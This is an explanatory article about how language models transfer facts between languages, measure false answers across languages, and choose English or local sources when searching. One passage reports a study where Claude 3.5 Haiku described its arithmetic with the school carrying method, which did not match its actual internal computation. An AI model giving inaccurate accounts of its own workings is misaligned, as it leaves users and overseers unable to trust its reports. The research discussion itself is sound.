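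Researchers took a small model trained on English text and continued its training on 60 billion tokens of Persian. They first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned any of 437 chosen people, places and other subjects, about 8.5% of the text. They then tested the model in Persian on 500 facts about those subjects, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. The model had to give the true sentence a higher probability than four false versions with plausible alternatives, such as Berlin. Any correct answers had to come from its English training, guesswork, or hints in the remaining Persian text.

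Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 39.9% right in Persian, which is its transfer score. Blind guessing among five options would give 20%, but a model that didn't know the facts would score somewhat higher because some wrong options are easy to reject. The original English model, which had no Persian training, got 26.0% of all the facts right in Persian, and 27.5% of the facts it had got right in English.

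The evidence for transfer is the 12-point gap between the 27.5% floor and the 39.9% score. If the model scores 27.5% on facts that did not transfer, the share that did is (39.9 − 27.5) ÷ (100 − 27.5), or about 17%. Using the 20% expected from blind guessing as the floor gives 25%. On either estimate, most of what the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian.

Two comparisons support this reading. The score was 59.7% with the full Persian text and 61.6% when a similar amount of text was missing but every sentence about the chosen subjects was left in, so losing text did not in itself lower the score. When the names were put back in sentences without useful information, the score fell to 35.6%. Unfamiliar Persian spellings are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the repetitive filler sentences may themselves have lowered the score.

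Facts transferred much better when their subjects were mentioned often in English. Scores were at about the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and 46 to 51% for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world, with a median of 284 English mentions, scored 25.0%, against 41.5% for globally known ones. The 25.0% is thin evidence, because the model knew so few of these facts in English that the score represents six right answers out of 24. The lower score is still what one would expect, and it suggests that local facts transfer least because they are rare in English.

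The experiment shows that a multilingual model cannot be assumed to hold one store of facts that it can use equally well in any language, but it does not estimate how well a current assistant transfers facts between languages. The model had 572 million weights, very few by today's standards, and was trained on Persian only after English. Persian also uses a different script from English, whereas Yorùbá spells many foreign names much as English does. Larger models do much better on ECLeKTic, though nobody has removed facts from their training text to measure how much of that is due to transfer. The Persian results are broken down by how common the subject is, so they cannot establish how well models transfer rare facts about subjects that are common in English text, such as Nigeria's fertility rate in a particular year.

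### When the English answer is the wrong one

Transfer can give a Twi speaker an answer about chemistry, foreign history or the Nigerian survey that no Twi page contains.

It can also give the English-speaking world's answer to a question whose right answer is local. As an illustration not taken from any study, suppose someone in Ibadan asks in Yorùbá which number to call in an emergency. American text often mentions 911 and British text 999, but Nigeria's national number is 112. If the model carries over the most common answer, it will respond fluently with a number that is correct in another country but useless in Ibadan. The fertility question is safer because it names the country.

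In *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, Kang and Kim (2025) collected factual exam questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic sources and machine-translated them into English. A small Gemini model got 78% of the Korean questions right in Korean and 68% in English. All four models did better in the original language on the Chinese and Korean questions, though two did better in English on the Arabic ones. Translation errors may account for some of the gap. But when Kang and Kim left the questions in Korean and told the models to "think in English", the small Gemini model's score still fell from 78% to 75%, so thinking in English seems to make models somewhat less accurate on Korean facts.

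Search changes which sources a model relies on. *Where's Waldo?* (Ki, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when documents in a model's input conflict, the model tends to follow the one in the language of the question. A model that answers from its weights has no document in that language to follow.

### Whether silence about the source is dishonest

If a model answers in Yorùbá with a figure it learned from English text and doesn't say so, the reader may assume the figure came from a Nigerian or Yorùbá source. The omission itself is hard to call a lie. A person who remembers that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, but not where they learned it, deceives nobody by giving no source, and a model has even less information about its source to withhold.

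Asking the model where it got the figure does not solve the problem. Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel calculations, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This is a single case in an older model, but it shows that a model's account of its own workings can be a plausible story learned from human text. The same could easily be true of its account of where it learned a fertility rate.

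The case for expecting disclosure from developers is stronger, because they know roughly how much of their training text is English, even though they cannot trace a particular fact. They can train a model to say that it consulted no document and that a figure like this one probably comes from English text. The word "probably" is needed because the source is inferred from the training mix, and that inference is weaker for a Yorùbá proverb than for an official statistic.

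Readers would soon skip a notice of this kind if it appeared under every answer. It matters most when the answer depends on the country, or when the user has asked for a source, as in the fertility question, where omitting the notice leaves half the question unanswered.

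## Measuring false answers across languages

Several studies have found that models say more false things in languages with little text, as one would expect from missing facts and poor transfer between languages. But a large study of 30 languages found no such pattern.

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count. As an invented example, suppose a model is asked the same 100 questions in English and Yorùbá. In English it gets 50 right and 45 wrong, and declines 5. In Yorùbá it gets 20 right and 40 wrong, and declines 40. Accuracy is 50% in English and only 20% in Yorùbá, but the model gives slightly fewer wrong answers in Yorùbá. Of the questions it answers, it gets 47% wrong in English and 67% wrong in Yorùbá.

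### Three ways to count errors

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single mark of right or wrong does not suit them. Yih, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, in *FActScore*, proposed a method for English that researchers have since extended to other languages:

1. A model splits the answer into atomic claims, short sentences that each state one thing. A paragraph about Nigeria's population might yield separate claims about the fertility rate, the year and the agency that ran the survey.
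2. Search software finds passages that bear on each claim in a reference source, usually Wikipedia.
3. A model reads the passages and labels the claim as supported or not supported.
4. The score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims, so an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40 scores 75%.

A claim counts as "not supported" if the reference either contradicts it or does not mention it. For an answer in Bengali, for example, researchers must also choose whether to check it against Bengali Wikipedia or translate it into English and use the English edition. *Multi-FAct* (2024) reports that translation changes scores little, at least for biographies originally in English.

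The second method uses a detector, a model trained to mark unsupported words. Researchers start with sound answers, have a language model plant errors in them and record their locations. They then train the detector on these examples to label each token in an answer as supported or unsupported by the reference text. Finally, they run the detector on new answers and report either the share of tokens it marks as unsupported or the share of answers with at least one such token.

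The third method is to ask short questions and grade each answer as correct, wrong or declined. *FactNet* (2026) applied it to 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia. GPT-4o had an error rate of 22% for facts in the best-resourced group of languages, 36% in the middle group and 44% in the lowest. It declined fewer than 4% of questions in every group. But the questions were built from English labels, so the rise in errors may come from rarer facts rather than the language of the question.

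Grading rules differ too. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) counts a refusal to answer an answerable question as incorrect, as NaijaFacts does. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives "not attempted" its own label but counts a correct answer in the wrong language as incorrect. Under that rule, a correct English answer to a Hindi question is an error even though it states nothing false.

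### Thirty languages and no clear pattern

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) is the study that found no relationship. The researchers picked articles from each language's own Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write about two questions per article, 51,133 in all. Eleven open models from six families (Llama, Aya, EuroLLM, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) wrote long answers from stored knowledge. A detector then compared each answer with the article.

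To train the detector, the researchers took about 30,000 English examples with planted errors and machine-translated them into the 30 languages. No detector is perfect, and this one was better in some languages than in others, so they corrected its counts. Two quantities go into the correction. Precision, *P*, is the share of marked tokens that really are unsupported. Recall, *R*, is the share of all unsupported tokens that the detector marks. If it marks *H* tokens out of *N*, about *P* × *H* of them are genuine errors. These are only a fraction *R* of all the errors, so

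estimated rate = (*P* × *H*) ÷ (*R* × *N*) × 100%.

Suppose the models write 10,000 tokens of Hebrew and the detector marks 600 of them as unsupported. Its precision in Hebrew was 82.75% and its recall only 32.97%. About 497 of the marks are therefore correct, and dividing by 0.3297 gives about 1,506 unsupported tokens, or 15.1% of the text. In Sindhi, a language of Pakistan and India, precision was 82.00% and recall 69.38%, so 600 marks in 10,000 tokens would give an estimate of only 7.1%.

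The corrected rates averaged between 7 and 12%, depending on the model. They did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, with about 18,000 articles, had the lowest rate at 5.83%, and Hebrew had the highest at 16.81%.

The correction produces much of that contrast. Removing it leaves about 6.7% for Hebrew and 4.9% for Sindhi, so a nearly threefold difference shrinks to a difference of about a third. The corrected rates depend on accurate estimates of precision and recall, and for 25 of the 30 languages ul Islam and colleagues measured these only on errors that GPT-4 had planted. For the other five, they also used errors marked by human annotators. Rates based on the two kinds of test correlated strongly, at 0.83, which the researchers take as justification for using planted errors elsewhere. This support is weaker than it looks, because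 both sets of rates start from the same detector counts and would tend to correlate anyway, and because all five languages have plenty of text.

Precision is also a problem because it depends on how common errors are. A detector that catches 80% of bad tokens and wrongly marks 2% of good ones has a precision of 94% when 30% of tokens are bad, but 78% when 8% are bad. Passages with six kinds of planted error probably contain more bad tokens than ordinary answers do. If so, the corrected rates are too high, and by different amounts in different languages.

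The choice of languages also limits the result. The researchers dropped several low-resource languages, including Hausa and Amharic, because even GPT-4 wrote them too badly to produce test data. Yorùbá, Twi and Icelandic are not among the 30 either. The finding that error rates do not follow the amount of text therefore covers only languages that GPT-4 could already write reasonably well, though these include some with little text, such as Basque and Sindhi.

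Smaller models generally had higher rates than larger ones, which fits most other work. Models that officially support more languages also had higher rates, but that correlation is based on a handful of model families that differ in many other ways.

### Studies that found more errors

*Multilingual hallucination gaps* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) applied the atomic-claim method to biographies in 19 languages. The researchers chose 485 people with Wikipedia pages in all 19, so the subjects stayed the same across languages. Six open models wrote the biographies, and a small Mistral model split them into claims and checked the claims. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because the researchers scored the biographies in three ways. The table gives the average percentage of supported claims.

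| Languages | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, English Wikipedia | Own-language prompt, own Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.7 | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| High-resource | 70.2 | 69.3 | 58.5 |
| Medium-resource | 64.7 | 61.3 | 47.8 |
| Low-resource | 56.9 | 47.6 | 44.4 |

Scores fall from top to bottom in every column, by an amount that depends on the set-up. The low-resource languages, which include Swahili and Tamil, score 17 points below English in the first column and 26 points below in the last.

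The comparison reverses when unsupported claims are counted per biography instead of measured as a share of all claims. In the middle column, an English biography contained 82 claims on average, and one in a low-resource language contained 34. Multiplying these by the unsupported shares gives roughly 23 unsupported claims in the English biography and 18 in the other. Someone reading a biography in Swahili will probably see fewer unsupported claims than someone reading one in English, but has less reason to trust each claim.

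The drop is even larger on short questions. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, translated English questions about capitals, countries and official languages into four languages. A Llama model with 70 billion weights named 86% of the capitals correctly in English, but about 44% in Hindi, 37% in Bengali and 31% in Urdu. Software marked an answer correct only if it contained the reference answer, so an unusual spelling could count as an error. But in a manual check, this rule agreed with human judgement in over 88% of non-English cases, and spelling cannot explain a drop of 40 points or more.

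The Icelandic evidence comes from *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026), which gave five open models a Wikipedia passage and a question whose answer appears word for word in it. Thoresen and Smart trained separate detectors for each language on errors planted by GPT-5-mini, then ran them on the models' answers to 1,000 questions per language. The benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, measures whether an answer agrees with the passage, not whether it is true. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the detector flagged at least one token.

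| Model (billions of weights) | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6) | 7 | 17 | 52 | 60 |
| Qwen3 (14) | 2 | 4 | 12 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 (12) | 3 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Cogito (32) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Cogito (70) | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 |

Every model does worst in Icelandic, though the gap is smaller for larger models. These figures are detector counts, uncorrected for precision and recall.

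*So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?* (Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma, 2026), a smaller study of Burmese and Armenian, used software to judge whether models' answers contradicted reference answers. On 50 Armenian questions, Gemini 2.5's contradiction rate rose from 30% to 42% when the researchers removed the supporting paragraph, and that of HyGPT, a model built for Armenian, rose from 24% to 56%. The study has no English comparison, so it cannot show whether models do worse in either language than in a well-resourced one.

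A model can get a low error rate by giving vague answers, which count toward the total but almost never contradict the reference. SeaLLM, a small regional model, contradicted the reference in only 5% of its Burmese answers about the disease mpox when it had no examples to follow, but 40 to 50% of its answers were so generic that they hardly answered the question.

### What could explain the conflict

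The studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to settle why they disagree. Researchers have tested some possible explanations, but often in only a few languages.

One obvious difference is that the models had a passage in the Icelandic study but not in the 30-language study. On its own, this should have produced the opposite pattern. A passage supplies the missing fact, so mainly the effect of the language remains, while both the missing fact and the language should affect a model answering from stored knowledge. Trivedi and colleagues tested removing a passage only in Armenian. Goldman and colleagues supplied one in their ECLeKTic test, but only in languages with plenty of text. Neither experiment measured how a passage changes the gap between a well-resourced language and a low-resource one.

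The choice of questions is a more promising explanation for the missing pattern, but it is untested. The 30-language study drew its questions from each language's own Wikipedia, so the questions in Sindhi were different from those in German. It used only articles of at least 2,000 characters with a certain amount of collaborative editing, and rejected those that editors had flagged as unreferenced or unfinished. In a small Wikipedia edition, the articles that meet these criteria may well be about famous subjects, which models know best. The biography study and the questions about capitals kept the subjects the same across languages, and accuracy fell in both. Asking the same questions in all 30 languages and running the same detector would test this explanation directly.

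#### Length and word splitting

Across the 30 languages, ul Islam and colleagues found that models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and so produced more unsupported tokens in total. But the rate of unsupported tokens had essentially no correlation with answer length (−0.05). Length can therefore explain why counts and rates disagree, but not why the rates show no pattern.

Answer length matters more when a single error makes the whole answer count as faulty. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions. Claude Opus, which averaged about 25 words per answer, tended to give more partly false answers than OpenAI's o3, which averaged 5. But o3 gave factually false answers more than 80% of the time, while Claude Opus was among the models with low rates of factual error.

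Word splitting could affect the Icelandic result. Models split words from low-resource languages into more tokens, and the detector can raise a false alarm on each one. If it wrongly marks 1% of tokens, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false mark in a correct answer is 10% for 10 tokens and 18% for 20. Thoresen and Smart name this as a possible cause but did not test it.

Their own figures suggest that scattered false alarms are not the main cause. For the 32-billion-parameter Cogito model, the detector marked 18% of Icelandic tokens and at least one token in 18% of Icelandic answers. Scattered marks would have appeared in far more than 18% of the answers, so the detector must mostly have marked whole answers. Some of those answers may still have been right. Icelandic nouns change form with their role in the sentence, and a detector might treat a correct name as unsupported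 because its ending differs from the one in the passage. An Icelandic speaker could check this conjecture by reading a few hundred marked answers.

Word splitting may also cause real errors. Datta and colleagues found lower accuracy in languages that models split into more tokens, but those languages also have less training text, so the two causes are hard to separate.

#### Weaker detectors

A detector that works badly in Icelandic could show a gap in truthfulness between languages where none exists, and one that misses errors in Sindhi could hide a real gap. Datta and colleagues tested whether detectors get worse in the same languages as the models. Their best detectors use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is wrong. They were scored on how often they rank a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where guessing would score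 50%. On the questions about capitals, the average score was 79% in English. In relative terms, it fell by 6% in Bengali and 11% in Urdu, while the models' accuracy fell by about two-thirds.

The comparison makes the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because guessing alone would score 50%, not zero. The Urdu detector lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing, but it still declined much less than the answers did. Detectors trained only on English did worse. One type fell to about 56% in Bengali and 52% in Urdu, barely above chance.

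Both the Icelandic study and the 30-language study trained their detectors on text in each language, so neither should have suffered that collapse. Danish answers from some of the larger models got roughly two to three times as many marks as German ones, but a weaker detector is unlikely to explain the difference, because Thoresen and Smart report nearly identical detector accuracy for the two languages, about 90%. They publish no accuracy figure for Icelandic and warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages.

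In the 30-language study, the detector performed worst in Hebrew, Cantonese, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. None is written in Latin letters, and most have a lot of online text. The detector's quality seems to have depended more on script than on the amount of text, which would make any relationship between that amount and error rates harder to see.

Software that compares two texts can be less reliable still. Of the 13 Armenian answers by Llama that counted as contradictions when the model had the paragraph, human readers judged nine to be true. Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, applied two such programs to the same set of Hindi chat replies by GPT-4o. One gave them 99.9 out of 100 for consistency and the other gave them 8.1. (The study also counts off-topic replies as hallucinations, so it is weak evidence about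 facts in any case.)

#### Thin reference articles

If an assistant gives Nigeria's correct fertility rate in Yorùbá, and a researcher checks it against a short Yorùbá Wikipedia article that does not mention fertility, the claim counts as unsupported and the model appears to have made it up.

For *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Bengali checked claims in biographies of 32 people per language, written by GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They checked the claims against one Wikipedia page in the same language as the biography, and separately against the whole internet. The table shows the percentage of claims they found support for.

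| Language | GPT-4, one Wikipedia page | GPT-4, internet | Gemini Pro, one Wikipedia page | Gemini Pro, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 88.4 | 97.3 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Arabic | 81.9 | 90.5 | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| Bengali | 61.2 | 97.5 | 57.8 | 82.0 |

GPT-4 scores 27 points lower in Bengali than in Spanish when its answers are checked against Wikipedia, but the two languages are level when the answers are checked against the internet. Gemini Pro's gap shrinks from 17.5 points to about 1. Arabic, which has more text than Bengali, scores lowest for both models in the internet check. People did the checking both times, so the change can't be due to a weak automated detector.

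Automatic checking makes the problem worse. When Gemini Pro scored claims against eight retrieved Wikipedia passages, it wrongly rejected 45% of GPT-4's Bengali claims. Letting it search the web cut this to 11%. Other steps also work less well in Bengali. For 86% of English claims but only 52% of Bengali claims, the search software's top five passages included the one that an English-only search tool had ranked first. GPT-4 made 0.14 mistakes per sentence when splitting Bengali text into claims, compared with 0.08 in Spanish.

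Thin references make true claims look false, so they can create an apparent gap between languages but are unlikely to hide a real one. This casts doubt on the last column of the 2024 biography study, which used each language's own Wikipedia as the reference. Switching from English Wikipedia lowered scores by 11 points for high-resource languages and 14 for medium ones, but by only 3 for low-resource ones, where the drop should have been largest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reference, because the switch also meant that the small Mistral model had to work in the original language, where it split low-resource biographies into 53 claims instead of 34.

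Thin references cannot explain the gap in the middle column of that study. Biographies in low-resource languages scored 24 points below English ones even when checked against English Wikipedia, which covers all 485 people. Vu and colleagues most likely found no such gap because they tested stronger models. The strongest models in NaijaFacts also lost little accuracy when the language changed.

Their scores also cover only relevant biographies, which leaves out some failures. In a larger set of 100 biographies per language, GPT-4 declined to write 27 in Spanish and wrote one that was irrelevant. In Bengali it declined only 3 but wrote 29 irrelevant ones. GPT-4 could therefore match its Spanish score in Bengali while giving Bengali readers many more irrelevant answers.

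## Which pages search-based assistants use

Most of the tests so far either gave a model nothing to search or gave it the right passage, but a commercial assistant has to find the passage itself. Someone who asks in Yorùbá for Nigeria's fertility rate gets an answer in Yorùbá, but the assistant can use English at every step before that, and the user sees little of it.

### From the question to the answer

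The model first decides whether to search. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, sent mental-health questions in seven languages to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini through the company's developer interface. The model could search the web but did so for only 12% of the questions without a request for sources, compared with 88% when the same questions ended with one. Answers written without a search still averaged more than 1,300 characters, so a reader could not tell from their length that the model had not searched. The user in the fertility example asks for a source, which probably makes a search more likely.

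If the model does search, it often writes several queries. *ChatGPT searches in English, even when you don't*, by the analytics company Peec AI, covers over 20 million queries that ChatGPT generated from more than 10 million prompts. ChatGPT typically started in the user's language and then switched to English. Peec AI reports that 43% of the queries for non-English prompts were in English, and that 78% of those prompts led to at least one English query. This second figure was 94% for Turkish and 66% for Spanish, the lowest of any language. The prompts come from the company's own platform, so they may lean towards questions about products and brands. An assistant may be even more likely to switch to English for a Yorùbá question because there are so few Yorùbá pages to find, but these figures don't show how often that happens.

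A search engine then ranks pages for each query. English queries mostly bring up English pages, but products differ in which pages they cite. In data from Temso, another company in this market, 85% of the pages cited by Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were in the prompt's language, compared with 70% for ChatGPT and 52% for Grok. Search Engine Land also reports that ChatGPT favours the English pages of multilingual websites, unlike Google's and Microsoft's products.

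Finally, the model translates whatever it takes from English pages into its Yorùbá answer. The user normally sees some links, but not the model's queries or the pages it left out.

*MARCA* (2026), a test of web search in English and Portuguese, suggests that some models translate Portuguese questions into English before searching. This works when English pages contain the answer, but fails for details found only on Brazilian pages.

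*CocoonBench* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 puzzles that require names from at least two languages other than English and Chinese. In one, the solver must identify a town from a church named only in French and a person named only in Serbian. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the ten models tested, solving 69.7% of the puzzles. Only 5.8% of errors came from staying in the language of the question or falling back on English. In 22.2% of errors the model switched to the wrong language, and in 37.8% it reached only some of the languages it needed. Strong models working at high effort can evidently leave English when a puzzle requires it. Everyday questions give them less reason to, because English pages nearly always offer some answer.

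### Same-day news in Hindi

An English page about the right event can still contain the wrong detail. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on current news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they collected articles from six regional BBC services, whose local journalists write their own stories. A Gemini model turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions a day, 2,100 in all. The chatbots answered them with web search turned on, typically within a day of the articles' publication.

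Accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish. Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Without GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six, accuracy was about 84% in Hindi and 92 to 95% in the other languages. All of these scores are inflated because the chatbots chose from five options. On a later day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points when they had to write their own answers.

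The gap between English and Hindi scores comes mostly from what the search finds, or from what the chatbots do with it. Weak Hindi doesn't seem to be the cause, because with search turned off, the chatbots got nearly 60% of the Hindi questions right, about as many as in English. Turning search on added 31 points to GPT-5's score in English but only 15 in Hindi.

English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, compared with 2.2% for Aaj Tak, a leading Hindi news site. The ranking of individual sites does not show what share of all citations went to English pages.

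One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but chatbots answered from English-language shipping reports, which gave 10 to 12% for a different period and scope. News stories contain many details that can differ in this way. A death toll rises during the day, one reporter counts the victims in a city and another those in the whole district, or two papers quote different sentences from the same speech. A chatbot that copies its source perfectly will still give the wrong detail if the question is about the other report. The fertility question carries the same risk if an English page gives an agency's estimate instead of the survey's figure.

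Suzgun and colleagues had three models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 38.8% of cases the search had found too little, and in 32.7% it had found a related source with different details. Such sources caused 38.5% of the errors in Hindi (about 8% of all Hindi answers) and 39.5% of the errors in French, where errors were half as common. They therefore account for only about four points of the ten-point gap between Hindi and French. Not all of them are in English, so English substitutes explain part of the Hindi gap, but probably not most of it.

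The answer key also favours the BBC's account. The question about sailors came from a BBC Hindi article, so 7% counts as right and 10 to 12% as wrong, regardless of which is closer to the truth. For a question about the border between India and Bangladesh, the source article's figure of 2,500 miles counted as correct and the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres did not. Every language has this problem, but it may affect Hindi scores more if fewer other outlets repeat the BBC's details. The scores are best read as a measure of agreement with the BBC, which is usually the same as being right.

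Other features of the study may have widened the gap:

- BBC Hindi ran more local, transport and education stories, which chatbots found harder in every language. Hindi still trails when the comparison covers education stories alone, though by less.
- All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have tilted the search results towards English.
- The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, so chatbots that comply must rely on other outlets. Claude never cited the BBC and GPT-5 almost never did, while Grok cited it for 28.5% of its answers.

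### Sources for questions in Twi

In their main study, Nguyen and colleagues tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in June and July 2026. They used English, Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Nepali, Hindi and Twi, which has far less text online than Hindi. Native speakers translated three questions: how doctors diagnose depression, what crisis help exists for suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental-health information are trustworthy. Annotators collected 30 responses per product in each language and recorded every link.

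On these questions, ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, and it gave none in 33% of its Twi responses. Annotators had written instructions to rerun any question that came back without sources, up to five times, so first attempts may have lacked sources even more often. A shortage of Twi pages cannot fully explain these results, and product design evidently matters a great deal. ChatGPT also gave no sources in 23% of its Japanese responses, and Google gave none in 30% of its Hindi ones, while Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language.

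The share of Twi sources that count as local depends on the definition. Nguyen and colleagues first counted only pages on the national domains of countries where people speak the language, such as .gh for Ghana, which gave 2.5% for Twi. They then added pages on other domains whose address contains a sign of the language, such as a language code or letters from its script, which raised the share to 37.6%. The Twi responses contained about 640 links, so roughly 16 went to national domains and another 225 to pages on other domains with signs of Twi in their addresses.

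Nguyen and colleagues did not name those 225 or so pages or check whether the links worked. Some may be Twi Wikipedia articles or pages that an international organisation translated. Others may be a website's automatic translations. Some might not be in Twi, because the standard two-letter code for Twi is "tw", which many websites use for Taiwan. All of this is conjecture, but the links are public, so a Twi speaker could open them and check.

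Even if the counts were perfect, the two measures would track different things. Ghanaian institutions publish largely in English, so a page on a Ghanaian domain may be local and still be useless to someone who reads only Twi. That person could read a Twi page from an American hospital, but it may list a crisis line that does not work in Ghana. The annotators were all in the United States, where an American crisis line would be the right answer, so the audit is weak evidence of what a user in Kumasi would get.

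### Query language and country

Language and country usually change together, since most people who search in Korean are in Korea. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, Zha and Chang (2026) separated their effects by sending Google the same health queries in English and in a local language from each of four Asian countries. The table shows the percentage of cited sources that were local.

| Country of the search | Query in English | Query in a local language |
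|---|---|---|
| Japan | 16.6 | 57.5 |
| Singapore | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Malaysia | 4.6 | 42.1 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 36.4 |

Changing only the query language multiplied the share of local sources by between 3.5 and 13.5. The share also varied by country when every query was in English, from 48.2% in Australia and 41.3% in the United Kingdom to 2.3% in India and 0.2% in Nigeria. Zha and Chang identified local sources by their country-specific web addresses, so Nigerian organisations with addresses ending in .com or .org would not count. That may lower the Nigerian figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

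They did not test Yorùbá, and the Asian results may not carry over to it. Japanese and Korean queries can match many domestic health pages. Nigeria's health ministry and statistics office publish in English, so a Yorùbá query can match few Nigerian pages. A well-worded English query that names the Nigerian survey may therefore be the best way to find a local source.

In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 1,901 news events from spring 2025 in nine countries and sent them to three search engines and four language models with web search. They asked each question in English and in the country's language, with the user's location set to either the United States or the country itself. When both language and location were local, search engines returned 41.3% domestic news sources on average, and the language models' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage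 points lower. For the other three combinations of language and location, the difference depended on the model.

This modest loss adds to a larger one, because most of the news that local users got from ordinary search engines was already foreign. Spanish has plenty of text, so a shortage of text cannot explain that high foreign share. The domestic share tended to be higher in countries with more registered web domains, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50% on every system. Kerche and colleagues used French as the local language of Haiti, where most people speak Haitian Creole, so even the Haitian results do not test a low-resource language. The models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old by now.

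In a small experiment, Żatuchin (2026, *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*) asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers, six times in each set-up. When Żatuchin asked from a connection in Tallinn, ChatGPT named an Estonian product in all six answers to the Estonian question, in four of six to the Russian one and in none to the English one. When Żatuchin asked in Turkish from Berlin, most answers recommended German products, in Turkish. These results suggest that the language of the question affects whether ChatGPT looks for local products, and that the location of the connection affects which country it treats as local.

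The effect disappeared for project-management software, where ChatGPT named no local product in any language. Żatuchin suggests that accounting software differs because it has to follow national tax law. If this is right, language should matter more for questions about benefits or school rules than about chemistry. The experiment also shows that background searches in English don't necessarily displace local content. Peec AI found at least one English query behind 94% of Turkish prompts, yet Żatuchin's Turkish questions from Istanbul returned Turkish accounting products and no global ones.

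### When the English page is better

Replacing a local source with an English one sometimes does no harm. A Yorùbá news page can only repeat the fertility rate from Nigeria's English-language survey report, and may miscopy it. An assistant that searched only in Yorùbá would probably find nothing, or just the one page that happened to mention a number.

Pages in the user's own language can also be worse than English ones. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims in seven languages. *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) reports that the chatbots failed on 55% of prompts in Russian and 51% in Chinese, compared with 43% in English. NewsGuard attributes this to chatbots relying on whatever is most widely available in a language, which in Russian and Chinese is often state media. But the chatbots failed less often in French (34%) and Italian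 (39%) than in English. *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025) also counts non-responses as failures, so some of the difference between languages may come from chatbots declining to answer.

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a newer round of testing for NewsGuard, which put ten pro-China falsehoods to eleven chatbots and counted only answers with false information. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers in Mandarin and 24% in English, although ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi repeated them more often in English. One falsehood was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence of a petition when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin it confirmed the petition and cited Xinhua, China's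 state news agency.

The subject of the claim made more difference than the language. Claims about Taiwan misled the chatbots in 33% of English answers and 38% of Mandarin ones, while claims about the West did so in 15% and 25%. Lin and Blachez think this is because few outlets abroad cover local Taiwanese news, which leaves state media to fill the gap. Each group had only five claims, so the ones about Taiwan may have been harder to refute. But NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a similar finding from Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, that AI tools give more inaccurate information where reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

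NewsGuard's results call for some caution because it sells data to AI companies and tests claims it already knows are circulating. Russian and Mandarin also have plenty of text, much of it under state influence, whereas the problem with Yorùbá is mainly that it has too little. All three languages share the risk that few pages cover a given topic. If only three Yorùbá pages discuss a topic and one of them is wrong, the assistant has little to compare it with, and an English source may be the best protection.

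Pages in other languages can also protect people who ask in English. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about conspiracy theories whose only existing rebuttal was in Turkish, which the chatbot found and explained to him in English. A sensible search would look for the page closest to the fact, whatever its language. For a local council decision in Uttar Pradesh, that is probably a Hindi newspaper.

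### Saying that the source is in English

An assistant can be right to use an English page and still mislead its reader by not mentioning it. Developers have much less excuse for failing to disclose English sources when the assistant searches the web than when it answers from stored knowledge, because the software has the address of every page it fetched.

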